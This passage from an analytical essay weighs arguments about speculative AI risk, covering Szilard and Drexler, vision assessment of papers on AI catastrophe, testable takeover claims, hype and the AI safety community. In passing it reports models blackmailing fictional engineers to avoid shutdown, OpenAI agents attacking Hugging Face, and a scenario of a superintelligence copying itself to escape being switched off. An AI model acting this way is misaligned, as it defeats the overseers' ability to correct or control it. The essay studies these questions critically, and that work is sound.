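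The philosopher Rebecca Roache disputed the second premise in a 2008 reply. She thinks people should direct their concern to wherever it does the most good, which need not be a current or likely issue. Like Price, she thinks a bad enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is very improbable. She also warns that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance at the stage when they could still change course.

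Her principle doesn't always favour the speculative issue, however. Suppose one problem is certain to harm 100 people and another has a 1% chance of harming a million. The expected harms are 100 and 10,000 people, so the second seems to deserve far more attention. But if work done today would prevent 10% of the first harm and only 0.01% of the second, because nobody yet knows how the technology would be designed, the comparison reverses:

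100 × 0.10 = 10 people

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 person

By Roache's own criteria, Nordmann could therefore be right to favour present problems. That depends on how much anyone can usefully do in advance, which can't be determined from a disaster's probability or size.

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, disputes the assumption, shared by Nordmann and many of his opponents, that thinking about a speculative technology means preparing for it. He accepts speculation if people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not present the result as applied ethics, which guides decisions. He calls such speculation explorative philosophy. In the mind-reading example, it would include the first three steps but not the instruction to lawmakers.

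*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* supports exploratory speculation, arguing that it can reveal neglected values, let people reframe an issue and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. But Grunwald's distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because an official who reads a vivid exploration of machines escaping control may well take it as advice. And sometimes a decision cannot wait until the knowledge is well established, as one physicist found in the 1930s.

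### The chain reaction and the assembler

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way it might be done. If some element released two neutrons whenever its nucleus absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and so on.

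In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting reactive molecules in exact positions. An assembler could also build another assembler, so their number could keep doubling. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might consume the living world, a prospect that became known as "grey goo".

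The arithmetic is alarming in both cases. Eighty doublings of one neutron give about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Drexler supposed that an assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings in ten hours:

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion assemblers

Both calculations are correct if nothing interrupts the doubling, but neither is evidence that the doubling can start. Szilard needed an element that nobody had identified, and Drexler needed a machine that nobody knew how to make.

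Each idea met a distinguished critic who was partly right. Rutherford was right about his own method, which was to bombard nuclei with charged particles. Nuclei repel these, so very few hit their target and the experiments used far more energy than they released. But neutrons have no charge and enter nuclei easily. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry, objected to Drexler in 2001 that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, already build molecules precisely. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley replied that these work in water and cannot make the many materials that water would spoil. Drexler fairly complained that Smalley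 was attacking a different machine. But although cells prove that some molecular machines can copy themselves, they don't prove that dry, general-purpose ones can.

| | Chain reaction in 1933 | Assemblers in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Nuclei contain a great deal of energy, and neutrons can enter them | Living cells build molecules and copy themselves |
| Still missing | A nucleus that releases more neutrons than it absorbs | A machine that copies itself without a living cell |
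| Possible test | Bombard each element with neutrons and count those that come out | Try single steps, such as placing one molecule |

An observer in 1933 could not have known that a chain reaction would work, but had no good reason to rule it out. A clue came in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up.

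Szilard treated his supposition as an open question. He applied for a patent, assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and looked for a suitable element. His experiments failed, and in December 1938 he told the Admiralty it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York had measured more than one neutron released per split, and in December 1942 a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

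No single measurement could have settled the dispute over assemblers. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* reports that Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to say whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. A US National Research Council committee considered the question in 2006, found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments. In 2004, Drexler and a colleague had argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, so grey goo was unlikely to arise by accident. Chemists have since made simple molecular machines and folded DNA into chosen shapes, but nobody has built a general assembler.

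Nordmann's advice has therefore worked well for nanotechnology so far. When he wrote, the toxicity of particles already in production was a more useful subject than an economy of universal abundance. But he also cited a claim that molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, which from 2007 means between 2027 and 2057, so the claim has not yet failed. In 1933 the same advice would have directed attention away from a weapon that was 12 years off. If people had instead followed Nordmann's example of global warming and begun by investigating the supposition, they would have done roughly what Szilard did, and his secrecy had very few drawbacks.

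The human brain proves that matter can think, much as cells prove that molecules can build, but it doesn't prove that people can make a superintelligence, which would be far more capable. As with assemblers, no single measurement would settle whether they can. But AI researchers can experiment on systems that already do a great deal of skilled work, whereas engineers in 1986 had nothing like a weak assembler to experiment on.

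### Counting the apocalypses that never came

Two cases chosen with hindsight can't show how often frightening predictions come true. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor uses a much longer list. After the First World War, politicians and writers expected new weapons to end civilisation. Later generations expected the same of nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. In the common pattern he finds, careful thinkers describe an extreme that would indeed be fatal, someone paints a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, and the qualifications drop out as the story spreads. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest. He argues that the unjustified step is from "possible in principle" to "soon", which is very close to Nordmann's complaint.

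Landau-Taylor concedes that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately. His list also mixes different kinds of prediction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrongly expected mass starvation in the 1970s. Nuclear winter, by contrast, is a claim about what would follow a large nuclear war. No such war has happened, so the lack of a nuclear winter does not count against the claim. Landau-Taylor also cites better evidence against it. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere faster than the models behind the theory had predicted.

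Landau-Taylor credits the normal operation of industry with solving pollution, but he also writes that most wealthy countries made the necessary improvements compulsory. If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, that is poor evidence that the warning was mistaken. A fair count would also include failed reassurances, such as Rutherford's.

With extinction there is a further difficulty, the one that affected the cosmic-ray argument about particle colliders: only survivors can count the failures. Suppose there have been ten warnings of human extinction, and compare two hypotheses: that each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that none had any chance. Somebody watching from another planet would see humanity survive all ten with a probability of about 35% on the first hypothesis and 100% on the second:

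0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

For a distant observer, humanity's survival would be some evidence that the warnings were unfounded. But people on Earth will find that every past warning failed, whether or not the warnings were unfounded, because in the other 65% of cases nobody is left to keep the record. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may still reason as the distant observer does.

This difficulty does not apply to every prediction on the list. Billions of people would have survived a famine in the 1970s, so its absence is ordinary evidence that Ehrlich was wrong. The same reasoning applies to any predicted collapse that some people would survive. The record is a good reason to distrust predictions that confidently give a date, but it is much less useful for judging whether people could control a superintelligence, because none of the earlier technologies was expected to outwit people.

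### Vision assessment and the 81 papers

As an alternative to speculative ethics, Nordmann proposed starting with vision assessment, which examines the assumptions behind a picture of the future. Assessors ask how credible the picture is, whether the technology would solve an acknowledged problem, who promotes the picture and why, and what it implies is wrong with the present. Urueña argues that vision assessment is itself a way of thinking about the future, and that Nordmann wrongly treated anticipation as if it always meant prediction. Comparing several futures can also remind people that none of them is fixed.

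The AI companies' hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe could be examined in this way. It rests on the factual assumptions that models will become good at alignment research before they become dangerous, and that people will be able to check that research. It also rests on the value judgement that the benefits of continuing are worth the risk. Because the hope allows the companies to carry on, an assessor would have reason to look harder at the factual assumptions.

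Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied this method to academic papers about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic literature, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, of which 45 were duplicates. After screening the abstracts of the other 188, they kept 110, then dropped 29 of those on closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

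They found that many papers described AI as humanity's competitor, and many assumed it would become conscious or sentient without explaining how. The papers also very often calculated dates and probabilities. One argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Yet almost none adequately considered what such a future would require, including investment, chips, training data, server farms and a favourable political climate. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote one of the few exceptions, arguing that shortages of resources and the laws of physics would limit growth in AI's abilities. AI has improved a great deal since then, so those limits have not stopped it yet.

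Omitting material conditions such as chips and electricity is a serious flaw in a paper that predicts when a machine will be built, since nobody can build one without them. The omission hardly matters in a paper about whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, because that argument assumes the machine already exists. Bareis and colleagues do not say how many of the 81 papers made claims that depended on material conditions. They also report their main findings as "many", "almost no" or "a few", so readers can't tell how lopsided the literature is without going back to the papers.

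The choice of sources also has a large effect. Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work because they expected it to be more rigorous. They acknowledge that this excludes some views, but in AI it also excludes much of the technical literature, which researchers publish first, and sometimes only, as preprints or on their organisations' websites. In August 2024, for example, the research group Epoch AI published a detailed study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030 given limits on electricity, chips and data, and delays inside computer systems. This is the subject Bareis and colleagues found missing. Their search phrases would also miss many peer-reviewed experiments on how AI systems pursue goals, which can be reported without mentioning extinction. So the review is good evidence that journal articles about AI catastrophe neglect material conditions, but not that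 worried researchers in general do.

### Whether these futures can be disproved

Bareis and colleagues write that the futures in this debate can be neither proved nor disproved, and that people can judge only how plausible they are. This is true of "AI will destroy humanity one day", but if a prediction gives a date, humanity's survival past that date would disprove it.

People can also test some parts of a scenario long before its final step. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual scenario for an AI takeover as a series of steps. The table lists four of the scenario's main claims, with findings that would count against each.

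| Claim in the scenario | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do | AI systems reliably do what their makers intended, even in situations unlike their training |
| An AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gain resources | Capable agents accept being switched off, even when this stops them from finishing a task |
| AI will improve itself faster and faster | AI does a growing share of AI research, but progress does not speed up |
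| A superintelligence could defeat any attempt to control it | Nothing direct until somebody builds one; successful control of weaker systems is indirect evidence |

Researchers already run experiments on the first two claims with existing systems, and measure progress for the third. Each of these tests can change the scenario's probability, though none can prove it. If the scenario requires all four claims to be true, and experiments lower the probability of one from 50% to 10%, the scenario's probability falls to a fifth of what it was, provided the others stay the same.

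Bareis and colleagues themselves rely on evidence of this kind when they cite Thorstad's limits on chips and computing as a reason to doubt rapid self-improvement. That reason makes sense only if facts about chips bear on the scenario. They also conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible prospects that policymakers should prioritise. But finding that most of 81 papers argued badly or left something out does not establish that their predictions are implausible, because that would require evidence about the claims in the table.

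### The popular arguments against worrying

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments that critics of AI doom make in the press and on social media, wrote out the premises, and found all three arguments unconvincing. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but readers can check the premises for themselves.

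One argument is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI does today. It depends on Nordmann's premise that concern is scarce, which Bareis and colleagues also accept. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of distraction and found few. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. They also cite a 2023 blog analysis in which interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while worries about extinction spread. This counts against the claim that one concern has displaced the other, but interest in present harms might have grown faster without the competition. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some distraction.

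A second argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human weaknesses, such as carelessness and greed, so people should work on those weaknesses and need not study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody has to study the possible disasters to learn which weaknesses matter most. They add that if every mistake counts as a weakness, the claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance.

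The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what the computers were doing and turn them off, although by 2023 he too was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse. In 2016 he was relying on a reassuring speculative conditional, that if somebody built a hostile superintelligence, people would notice in time and be able to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would foresee the attempt and copy itself elsewhere. They infer this largely from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, which includes skill at planning and persuasion. This is a fair reply to somebody who has granted such a machine for the sake of argument, but it is not evidence that anyone could build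 one.

Pinker's advice concerns an earlier stage, for which evidence is available. It would work only if developers could recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and would then agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because new abilities have surprised the developers of earlier models and no leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023. But the request to pause was general and came before any disaster, and the laboratories might respond differently to a specific warning sign or a serious accident.

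## How expectations shape what is built, and whose interests they serve

In April 2025 investors led by SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI to pay for research on AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this the largest funding round ever by a private technology start-up at the time. Nobody had built AGI, and the investment made it more likely that somebody would. An expectation is performative when it changes the future it describes by moving money, effort or policy. Such forecasts are hard to assess because the people who make and believe them may help to bring the event about.

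### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente studied this process in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, quote his view that technological promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". They wanted researchers to study how people use predictions to win resources and coordinate their work, rather than make predictions themselves. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, likewise treat an expectation as a present picture of what a technology will be able to do, so researchers can study its effects whether or not it comes true.

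The history of computer chips shows how a promise can lead to its own confirmation:

1. Somebody makes a promise. In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that it would rise from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975.
2. Other people believe the promise and commit money to it. Chipmakers built factories, and computer companies designed products for chips that did not exist yet.
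3. The promise becomes a requirement. Moore slowed the predicted pace to a doubling every two years, and in the early 1990s the American industry began to publish a shared roadmap of what its suppliers had to achieve, and when. A company that missed the schedule could expect its rivals to overtake it.
4. The chips arrive roughly on time, and people cite them as proof of "Moore's law".

The chips were good evidence that the industry could keep up this pace when it organised itself around the goal, but poor evidence of what would have happened if nobody had believed Moore.

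Belief and money can't make every technology work, however. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, which researchers had promoted for decades as a way to end the shortage of donors. The human body rejected the organs because they were too foreign, but animals were similar enough to people to pass on diseases. Surgeons did not put a genetically modified pig's heart into a living patient until 2022, and he died two months later. Brown and Michael also point out that people tend to adjust their memories of old predictions to fit what happened. Anyone judging a forecaster's record should therefore use what the forecaster wrote at the time.

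AI has gone through similar steps. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved predictably as they grew, and the success of ChatGPT persuaded many investors that larger models would be worth the cost. Companies then had to spend heavily to keep up with one another. The resulting progress is real, but anyone who extends the trend to 2030 is also predicting that investors will keep believing in it.

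The same process can speed up a race that nobody wants, since each company treats its rival's hurry as a reason to hurry. The race can do damage even if superintelligence is impossible. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the harm that AI laboratories cause on "reckless experiments motivated by the pursuit of superintelligence".

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

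A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, lists Y2K among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers warned that the programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

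How much that quiet day says about the warning depends on the repairs. Suppose an observer had given a 50% chance that the fault was serious, meaning that it would cause a major breakdown with a probability of 80% if nobody repaired it and 5% if they did. If it was not serious, there would be no breakdown either way. After a quiet New Year, the observer should give these probabilities that the fault had been serious:

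With repairs: (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

Without repairs: (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

When people fix the problem they were warned about, the lack of a disaster is almost no evidence against the warning. Lists of failed apocalypses, such as the one in Palladium, are misleading if they count these cases as false alarms.

But anyone whose prediction fails could claim that it failed because people heeded it. Some critics of the Y2K effort pointed out that countries that prepared late, such as Italy, also had few failures. Others replied that those countries relied less on computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Better evidence came from engineers who set a computer's clock forward before repairing it and watched whether its programs failed. Someone who says that safety work has prevented an AI disaster should likewise be able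 to show what a model did before and after the work.

### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

Warnings about AI could be self-fulfilling. Language models learn from text, and a lot of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on it might learn that this is how an AI behaves.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and one from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's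 makers intended. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of these dilemmas but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

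Stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in situations the stories didn't cover, while stories about badly behaved AI had a small effect that was limited to the situations they covered. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may show little more than that the model had hardly any preference. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed neutral as well as gloomy discussion, so the result doesn't show that warnings were responsible.

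Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers train them to be helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on the bad stories chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. The good stories still helped. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Bad stories added late in training did have a lasting effect. These models were far smaller than commercial ones and only picked answers to questions, so their choices may not predict what a capable agent would do.

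In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe earlier tests in which models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company's view that the behaviour came mainly from internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Additional training on stories about ethical AI improved the models' behaviour in tests. However, *Teaching Claude Why* also attributes the behaviour to a gap in Anthropic's own safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover models using tools as agents. Silicon Canals (2026) first reported science fiction as a proven cause, then published a correction in October calling it the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

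*Social Priors* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI users can change how far a model trusts and cooperates with others, and that text about misaligned AI changes a model in a different way. The effect depends on what the text describes, so "negative talk about AI" is too broad a category. Developers have good reason to add examples of well-behaved AI to their training data, but these experiments give people much less reason to stop publishing warnings, particularly since developers can choose what goes into that data.

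### Sociotechnical imaginaries

An expectation usually concerns one technology and often includes a date. Sociotechnical imaginaries are broader. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). People who share an imaginary also share an idea of the social order that science and technology can bring about and that will support further advances.

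"AI agents will do most office work by 2030" is an expectation, and it fails if the agents can't do the work. A government's vision of a nation made rich and secure by AI becomes an imaginary once ministries, budgets and laws depend on it. The vision can survive many failed expectations because officials can attach it to the next technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study argued that governments find such visions hard to abandon once they have invested in them, because they need returns on the investment.

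Oldenburg and Papyshev applied the idea to the dispute over AI risk. They chose one text to represent each of three camps:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development;
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that more technology can solve any material problem;
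- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends the right not to build it.

They compared what the texts say about the future, who should hold power, the role of science, and how much people can still change. They concluded that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They recommend that governments instead observe what AI does, try policies on a small scale, and revise them.

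The comparison is useful because it treats the worried, the enthusiastic and the critics of present harms alike. But "this will happen unless governments act" is not really determinism, since anyone who says it must think that governments can act. MIRI may be far too certain of disaster, but that is a different mistake. One text per camp is also a very small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they did not trace how such ideas reach policymakers. The similar assumptions they find in the European Union's AI Act, and in an American order that regulated models by the computing power used to train them, are not evidence of influence. Their recommendation works well for harms that people can survive and learn from. They raise the objection that loss of control might allow no second attempt, but do not resolve it.

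### Deep hype and wishful worries

Belsunces Gonçalves is more hostile to the idea of AGI. *Deep Hype* is a theoretical paper based on blog posts, interviews, testimony and company documents by prominent supporters of AGI. It doesn't explain how its author selected these sources, beyond noting that ChatGPT helped find some of them. It sorts the supporters' claims into nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

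Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation that are too distant and vague for almost anyone to check now, so investors can stay excited for years. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that AGI is a fiction mistaken for science, and that it helps venture capitalists gain money and influence at the expense of democratic control.

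The paper is most convincing about the vagueness of claims about AGI. It cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by at least $100 billion in profits, a definition of some use to investors but almost none to safety researchers. But some of the predictions it discusses have dates. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and others can compare his forecast with events if they first agree on a definition. The paper also says that AGI is not technically feasible, after citing researchers on both sides. AI's progress since 2025 makes such a confident denial harder to defend.

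Its claim that the people it groups together share a single political programme is weak too, because by its own description some of them want strict central control of AI and others want no regulation at all. It also places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause six days after a Senate hearing in May of that year, but the letter appeared in March, nearly eight weeks before the hearing.

Both Belsunces Gonçalves and the review of 81 papers on AI catastrophe call existential risk a "wishful worry". The historian David Brock used the phrase in 2019 for problems that it would be nice to have. One of his examples, listed by SuperHi, is how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has greatly lengthened their lives. According to The Technium, critics with such worries are worrying about something the inventors wish were real. Someone who worries about bored 200-year-olds has already accepted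 the promoters' claim that the treatment will work.

The phrase fits AI only in part. People who fear superintelligence accept that a very powerful machine could exist, which the companies would like investors to accept too. But extinction is not a problem anyone would like to have. Whether the worry is misplaced depends on whether people can build the machine and control it, and calling the worry wishful doesn't settle either question.

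### The claim that fear sells AI

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued that the AI industry itself had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Ball thinks that the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding, and that the supposed danger is part of the myth. Others have made a simpler version of the argument:

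1. AI companies gain attention, investment or favourable rules when people fear AI.
2. They promote the fear for that reason.
3. Therefore the fear is unreliable.

Warnings of an AI apocalypse certainly bring AI companies attention. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) suggests that they also help sales, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. That is plausible, but companies can convince investors of that power just as well by promising cures and abundance, which are less likely to make voters demand a ban. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (The Indian Express, 2026) complains that OpenAI admitted only much later that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If such incidents were good advertising, OpenAI would have had a reason to publicise this one sooner.

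The companies may also gain when people describe such incidents as an AI "going rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who made mistakes. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. This criticism is stronger than the one about advertising because investigators can check it against what the engineers did.

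Regulation could benefit the companies in a different way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring the laboratories with the most advanced models to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage.

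Some parts of the plan could have that effect. A $20 million assessment is trivial for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion but ruinous for one with $20 million, so it could protect large companies from small competitors if the law covered both. Other parts would hurt the leading companies. A compulsory wait is worst for the company with the strongest model, because it gives rivals outside the law time to catch up. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice, although a short delay may be worthwhile for a company that wants to look responsible. Sacks's charge is therefore reasonable as a question about particular rules, but it doesn't help settle whether the models are dangerous, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

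The Indian Express calls talk of existential threats from AI "a cynical misdirection". It also says the 2023 pause letter implied that governments should stay out of the way, although the letter called on them to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause. Ball does not think the warnings are purely cynical. He believes Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and that the industry has come to believe its own myth. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that for some people the warnings may be a marketing strategy, "at least in part".

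The fear is much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines in the 1960s, and the writer Vernor Vinge developed the idea in 1993. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI began. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes months spent among people with the same fear just over a decade ago, when AI had little presence in ordinary life. They did not persuade O'Connell, but they can't have invented the danger to sell Claude or ChatGPT. The worry seems to have helped create Anthropic, whose founders, Doyle recalls, left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns. The founders may still have found later that the worry was good for business, and companies can choose which old ideas to repeat.

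This argument also doesn't easily explain the people who left the companies. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Former employees may still have an interest, such as owning shares or enjoying the publicity. Their leaving is evidence that they meant what they said, though they could still be wrong about the risk.

Even if the first two premises were true, rejecting the fear because of a company's motive would be the genetic fallacy. The motive matters for warnings that rest only on the company's word, but not for the arguments of Good and Bostrom or for experiments that outsiders can repeat. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) argues more modestly that the public, which helps to fund the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn about its dangers.

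Other people profit from dismissing the risk. Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, has written that slowing AI down will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". The chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says that everyone telling the story of AI doom is selling something, then promises "the most magical age in human history", a promise that would work equally well as advertising.

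The tobacco industry showed that reassurance can be profitable. In *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, onepercentrule quotes the words "Doubt is our product" from a tobacco executive's 1969 memo, but acknowledges that the comparison with AI is limited. Tobacco companies were spreading doubt about harm for which there was already ample evidence, whereas the dispute over superintelligence concerns a machine that nobody has finished building. People may honestly doubt or fear its dangers.

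## The AI safety community studied as a knowledge-making group

Many people who fear advanced AI have nothing to sell, so the profit motive can't explain their beliefs. Researchers can instead study how these people find things out: what they read, whom they trust, where they publish and who pays for the work. Karin Knorr Cetina supplied the main concept for such studies in her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*. An epistemic culture is the set of practices and institutions a group uses to produce what it counts as knowledge.

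Knorr Cetina compared a high-energy physics laboratory with a molecular biology laboratory. The physicists worked in huge teams around a single detector and spent much of their time studying its errors. The biologists mostly worked alone at a bench, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it until it worked, without finding out why it had failed. Knorr Cetina called these ways of working "machineries" of knowledge. Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures* (the title doesn't refer to AI alignment), explain that a different machinery would have produced different knowledge. That doesn't make the results fictions, but each machinery catches some kinds of mistake and misses others, so knowing how a group works helps an outsider decide how far to trust it.

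### From mailing lists to government

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the fear that machines could escape control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that as machines became more capable, the danger of their dominating humans would come closer. The present community began to form in the 1990s on mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, took part in the best-known one, the Extropians list. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI. At first he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but he later decided that it would probably be fatal.

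LessWrong opened in 2009 and grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. At about the same time, young philosophers at Oxford founded the first effective altruist organisations, which raised money for causes such as mosquito nets. Some effective altruists came to think that preventing extinction would do even more good, and they brought donors with them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that from January 2024 the funder put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI". In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November when his exchange went bankrupt.

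Members also took jobs in companies and government. Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the American government's centre for AI standards. METR, which tests the most advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Others work on policy or in the press. The researcher Jacob Metcalf says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the community, estimates in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety.

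### The Ahmed study and its four sites

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) is the most detailed sociological account of this community. Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund. They looked at people's disciplines and institutions, and at how the community recruited them. Many had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. The team then examined practices at four "sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping movements had merged into one "epistemic community", which sustains itself because the same activities recruit members and produce knowledge.

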